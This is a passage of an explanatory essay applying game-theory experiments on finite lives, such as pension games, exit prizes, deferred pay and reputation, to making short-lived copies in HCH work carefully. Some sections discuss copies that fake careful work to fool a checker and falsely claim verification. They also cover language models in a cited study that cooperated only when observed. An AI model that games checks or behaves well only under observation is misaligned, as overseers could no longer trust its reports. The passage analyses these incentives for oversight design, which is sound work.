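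Players don't need to be certain that the next player will follow the rule. If the next player rewards support with probability *p* and never rewards a refusal, supporting earns 15 + 35*p* on average. That is more than the 30 from refusing if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. But the line must not have a known last player. That player would have no reward to expect and so would refuse to support, which would remove the previous player's reason to support, and so on back to the first player by backward induction. Offerman and colleagues avoided this by giving the line a 90 percent chance of continuing after each choice.

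The students supported the previous player in only 5 of 31 choices. In a second version, the researchers passed on an earlier participant's recommendation to follow the rule, and support rose to 11 of 30 choices. But 42 percent of the students in that version planned never to support anyone. Players who gave support then received it 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those who refused. At those rates, a player would earn about 36 guilders by supporting and about 42 by refusing.

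The rule's strictness also caused problems. When Offerman and colleagues randomly combined the students' written plans in a simulation, support fell from 37 percent to 7 percent, because players who follow the rule permanently stop giving support after a single refusal. Without the recommendation, support stayed at about 18 percent.

A later study, *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), compared organizations that replaced one of their two members at a time with organizations that replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to the organization's history, as the theory requires. But the study found "at best weak support" for the idea that this overlap increases cooperation.

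### The last period of each life

In the pension game, old players only have to wait for their money. The problem is harder if members still have work to do in their last period. Helland, Hovi and Monkerud (2012) studied this case in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?*, thinking of politicians who will not stand for re-election. Members stay for three periods, and each group has one new member, one in the middle period and one about to leave. In each period, a member can either keep 100 units or contribute them, which pays 60 units to each of the three members.

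Suppose members contribute in their first two periods and keep everything in the third, and that all contributions stop for good if a new or middle member fails to contribute. A new member who follows this pattern earns 460 units over three periods, and one who refuses from the start earns 360. A middle member earns 340 over the remaining two periods by following the pattern and 260 by refusing. But a departing member earns 180 by contributing and 220 by keeping everything, and the others have no later chance to respond. Departing members do not contribute in any equilibrium of this game.

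Some groups may accept that members will stop contributing near the end of their time in the group. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle describe "seniority equilibria", in which members contribute until a set age and then stop. Cremer similarly shows that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

Helland and colleagues tried to motivate departing members with a prize. In one version of the experiment, the two remaining members saw the contributions and could then vote, at no cost to themselves, to give the departing member a prize of 50 units. Contributing and winning the prize earned that member 230 units, slightly more than the 220 from keeping everything. Departing members contributed 75 percent of the time in this version and 15 percent without a prize.

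The prize was more than an incentive, though. Computer players replaced some of the students in the last two periods, and everyone knew these players would vote against the prize once cooperation had broken down. In groups where that had happened, 42 percent of departing members still contributed, compared with none in the version without a prize. Helland and colleagues suggest that the prize may have drawn people's attention to cooperation. They had only eight groups in each version, so these figures are rough.

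### Can such a group reach a copy?

Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* that a lasting group can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome, as long as its members live and overlap for long enough. A copy that answers one question and ends doesn't meet this condition, because it exists for only one period.

Players in the pension game also act only once, but they are still there when the next player responds. Developers could put a copy in the same position by letting it run for a few hours after it answers. The asker would read the answer in the meantime and decide whether those hours are pleasant for the copy. In HCH, the asker is usually another copy, which gains nothing by judging fairly. It might still judge fairly if it gives up little by doing so, since Helland and colleagues' students cast 80 percent of their votes in favor of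 the prize.

A copy could also behave like a long-lived player if it cared enough about its successors. The players in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) have finite lives but value the future as an infinitely lived player would, because they care about their successors. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) describes a setting closer to a series of copies, where each newcomer has the same preferences as the player it replaces but no memory of earlier events. Such a newcomer can respond to a predecessor's carelessness only if someone reports it, so developers would have to give each new copy a record of how earlier copies behaved.

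### A name that outlives its owner

A short-lived person can also have a reason to protect a long-lived name. David Kreps, who helped develop the reputation model of the prisoner's dilemma, developed this idea in a 1990 essay on corporate culture. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) describe a version in which a seller buys a business name, trades under it for one period and then sells it. If the seller hasn't abused the name, the next owner pays the same price.

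Suppose the name costs 8 points, honest trading earns 10 and cheating earns 15. An honest seller gets the 8 points back by reselling the name and finishes with 10, while a seller who cheats can't resell it and finishes with 7. Honesty earns more whenever the name costs more than 5 points, which is the extra gain from cheating. A seller who trades for only one period can still have a reason to be honest, because the sale of the name comes afterwards.

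A copy won't last long enough to benefit from a good reputation, but the original can. If Hugh's copies answer well, researchers may trust him more and pay him for further copies. His reputation then depends on the copies' work, much as a company's reputation depends on its employees' work.

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) modeled how a group's shared reputation affects its individual members. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists do whatever benefits them. Customers see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. They give a well-paid task to members with no known history of cheating and a worse one to the rest.

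In the simplest version, an opportunist in a mostly honest group stays honest if

*G* < *x* × *δ* × (*B* − *b*).

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, and *x* is the chance that a later customer knows about it. *B* and *b* are the values of the better and worse tasks, and *δ* is the weight the member gives to the next period, including the chance of still being in the group. If the tasks are worth 10 and 4 points and customers find out half the time, the right-hand side is 3*δ*. When *δ* is 0.9, that equals 2.7, so cheating to gain 1 point isn't worthwhile.

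A copy that ends after one answer has a *δ* of zero, which makes the whole right-hand side zero, so a selfish copy would cheat for any gain. Tirole's members avoid this problem because they leave at random and never know which period is their last. Hugh has a future, so he wants his copies to be careful, but he can't control them once they start. He could practice careful work beforehand, or refuse to be copied if he doubts himself.

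Tirole also found that a group can struggle to recover from a bad reputation. If all its opportunists cheat in one period, customers may distrust newcomers too, because they can't tell who has had a chance to cheat. If this distrust lasts long enough, newcomers have little to gain from honesty and start cheating as well. The bad reputation can then continue long after the first cheaters have left.

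### Pay that arrives later

The labor economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that employers can discourage shirking by making pay rise with age, even if productivity does not. As Burkhauser and Quinn explain, a worker's pay over a whole career has to match the value of what they produce, but it doesn't have to match in any single year.

A worker might produce 100 units a year for three years and earn 60, then 100, then 140. By the end of the first year, the employer has held back 40 units, which the worker would lose if fired for shirking. But a worker who has already received the last wage has no deferred pay left to lose. Deferred pay therefore deters shirking in the last period only if some of it, such as a pension, comes afterward and depends on the work done in that period.

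Lazear saw mandatory retirement as part of the same bargain, because workers who earn more than they produce late in their careers may want to stay too long. On this account, holding back pay to prevent shirking leads to a fixed ending. Lang objected that holding back pay must have costs, because otherwise employers would never need to watch workers for shirking.

Huck, Seltzer and Wallace tested deferred pay in a three-period experiment in *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*. In theory, firms should pay nothing in the first period, when workers make an effort, and pay wages in the third. Deferred pay did raise effort, and in about 70 percent of cases workers chose the best effort for the wages on offer. But even if the arrangement works as intended, a selfish worker makes no effort in the last period.

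A firm also has an end-game problem, because it gains by refusing to pay once the work is done. The version Huck and colleagues published in 2011, *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts*, therefore compared firms that could commit to later wages with firms that could not. This problem would be worse for a copy, which can't complain about a broken promise once it has ended. Hugh can, so developers could sign a contract to pay him after they have checked the copies' answers.

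This works only if the copy cares about Hugh's income; otherwise, no payment to him makes a difference. Suppose careful work takes effort that the copy counts as a loss of 10 points. Hugh receives 200 points for each answer unless developers find it careless, and they check one answer in ten. If they always detect carelessness, a careless answer loses Hugh 20 points on average, so the copy will be careful if it values each of his points at more than half of one of its own. If they detect only half of the careless answers they check, the average loss falls to 10 points, and the copy would have to value Hugh's points more than its own.

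Rewarding answers that pass a check also rewards answers that merely look careful to the checker. This matters most for hard questions, which are the ones HCH is meant to answer. Developers could reduce the problem by checking small pieces of work, such as single steps of a proof.

Deferred pay is much easier to use if the machine is a model trained to predict Hugh's answers, because Hugh himself writes the training answers. Developers can hold back part of his pay until they have checked a sample of his answers.

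### Punishment before the round ends

In a public goods experiment published in 2000, Fehr and Gächter let group members see what each of the others had contributed and then pay to reduce that person's earnings. Contributions held up even in the final period, because members could still respond to one another's contributions after making their own.

In the earlier public goods game with four people and 20 tokens each, a person gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. If each of the other three responds by taking away more than 4 tokens, the free rider ends up with less than they would have had by contributing everything.

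But a selfish player would never punish anyone in the last period, since punishing costs tokens and can't improve anyone's later behavior. Backward induction therefore predicts no punishment and no contributions. The threat works because some people will pay to punish unfairness even if they gain nothing by it. Punishment is also wasteful, because both the punisher and the person punished lose tokens.

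Any penalty for a copy would have to come before it ends. The asker could cancel a promised evening of leisure or, if the copy wants to keep running, end it early. Someone therefore has to judge the answer within the copy's short life. They may spot an arithmetic mistake in minutes but could need weeks to find an error in a long argument. If the asker can punish only visible faults, a selfish copy may work on making its answer look good and falsely claim to have checked it.

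Follow-up questions would make this kind of lie riskier. In Ought's variant of HCH, the asker can send further messages, so it could pick one step the copy claims to have checked and ask how. A copy that couldn't explain would lose its evening. But the asker also has limited time, and may prefer to spend it on its own answer.

### Choosing people who need no future

Developers could avoid the need for rewards and penalties by copying someone who cooperates even when no further interaction will follow. The obvious test is how candidates behave in a last round, because those who only imitate reciprocators behave like them until then.

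Suppose the candidates resemble Gächter and Falk's workers, about 48 percent of whom were reciprocators and 20 percent imitators. If the candidates expect more rounds after a test, both groups pass, and only 71 percent of those who pass are reciprocators. If they all believe the round is the last, only the reciprocators pass. If half of the imitators suspect that more rounds will follow and so behave well, reciprocators make up 83 percent of those who pass.

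A job interview can't be a true last round, because a candidate who wants the job expects something to follow. The test therefore works best if candidates don't know about it. Developers could also test a copy of each candidate, which would be in the same situation as the copies in HCH. A selfish copy would have no reason to pretend, unless it wanted to win the job for its original. Developers could remove that motive by paying the original the same whatever the result, as long as the copy believed them.

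A single test is unlikely to catch a rare lapse. A person whose copies are careless one time in twenty would pass one test 95 percent of the time, but would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing 60 in a row. The earlier example with 100 subanswers required an error rate of no more than about one in 145, and showing with similar confidence that a candidate was that reliable would take about 430 tests without an error. Developers could run this many by starting a fresh copy for each test, so that no copy learned what the tests were like.

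Elections provide some evidence of how selection works outside the laboratory. In most studies, departing members of the US Congress attend less often but vote much as before. Helland and colleagues report that researchers often attribute the steady voting to selection, since voters tend to elect people who already share their views. Voters seem to be worse at selecting people who will keep attending, so choosing someone for their convictions doesn't guarantee their effort.

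An experiment with language models shows how convincing an imitator can be. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize their own long-term reward in a game where one player can give up some reward so that another gains more than the giver loses, and the same two players never meet twice. In games with no fixed end where players couldn't share information, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never gave anything. When recipients could tell everyone how a giver had behaved, the same models gave 69 to 100 percent of the time. In games with a known end, they mostly refused to give even when recipients could report on them.

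A tester who saw only the games with public reports and no fixed end would have concluded that all four models cooperate reliably. The models had instructions to act selfishly, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do without those instructions. Some models designed mainly for conversation kept giving even when the game had a known end.

### Leaving the end uncertain

A later reward can still matter to a copy that doesn't know whether its answer is its last. Zhu and colleagues prove that giving can be an equilibrium among selfish players in their game if the game has no fixed end, everyone can learn how the others behave, and players give the next round a weight of at least *c*/*b*. Here *c* is the cost of giving and *b* is the benefit to the recipient.

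Suppose a selfish copy loses 10 points from the effort of answering carefully and gains 40 points from another day of life. If developers never keep a careless copy, it will answer carefully when doing so gives it more than a 10/40, or 25 percent, chance of being kept.

Uncertainty about whether it will be kept gives a selfish copy a reason to work harder only if its first answer affects what happens later. If developers kept copies at random, regardless of their answers, the copy would have no such reason unless someone could respond to its answer on the extra day.

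The copy also has to believe it has a real chance of another day, and it can estimate that chance if it knows how the developers run the scheme. If they keep only one careful copy in a thousand, another day would have to be worth more than 10,000 points to justify 10 points of effort. If a kept copy knows that no copy ever gets a third day, it has no selfish reason to be careful on the second.

An uncertain end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because everyone refusing to cooperate is still an equilibrium. Experienced players generally cooperate more when the ending is random. But the students in Offerman and colleagues' experiment rarely supported the previous player without a recommendation, even though the line of players always had a 90 percent chance of continuing.
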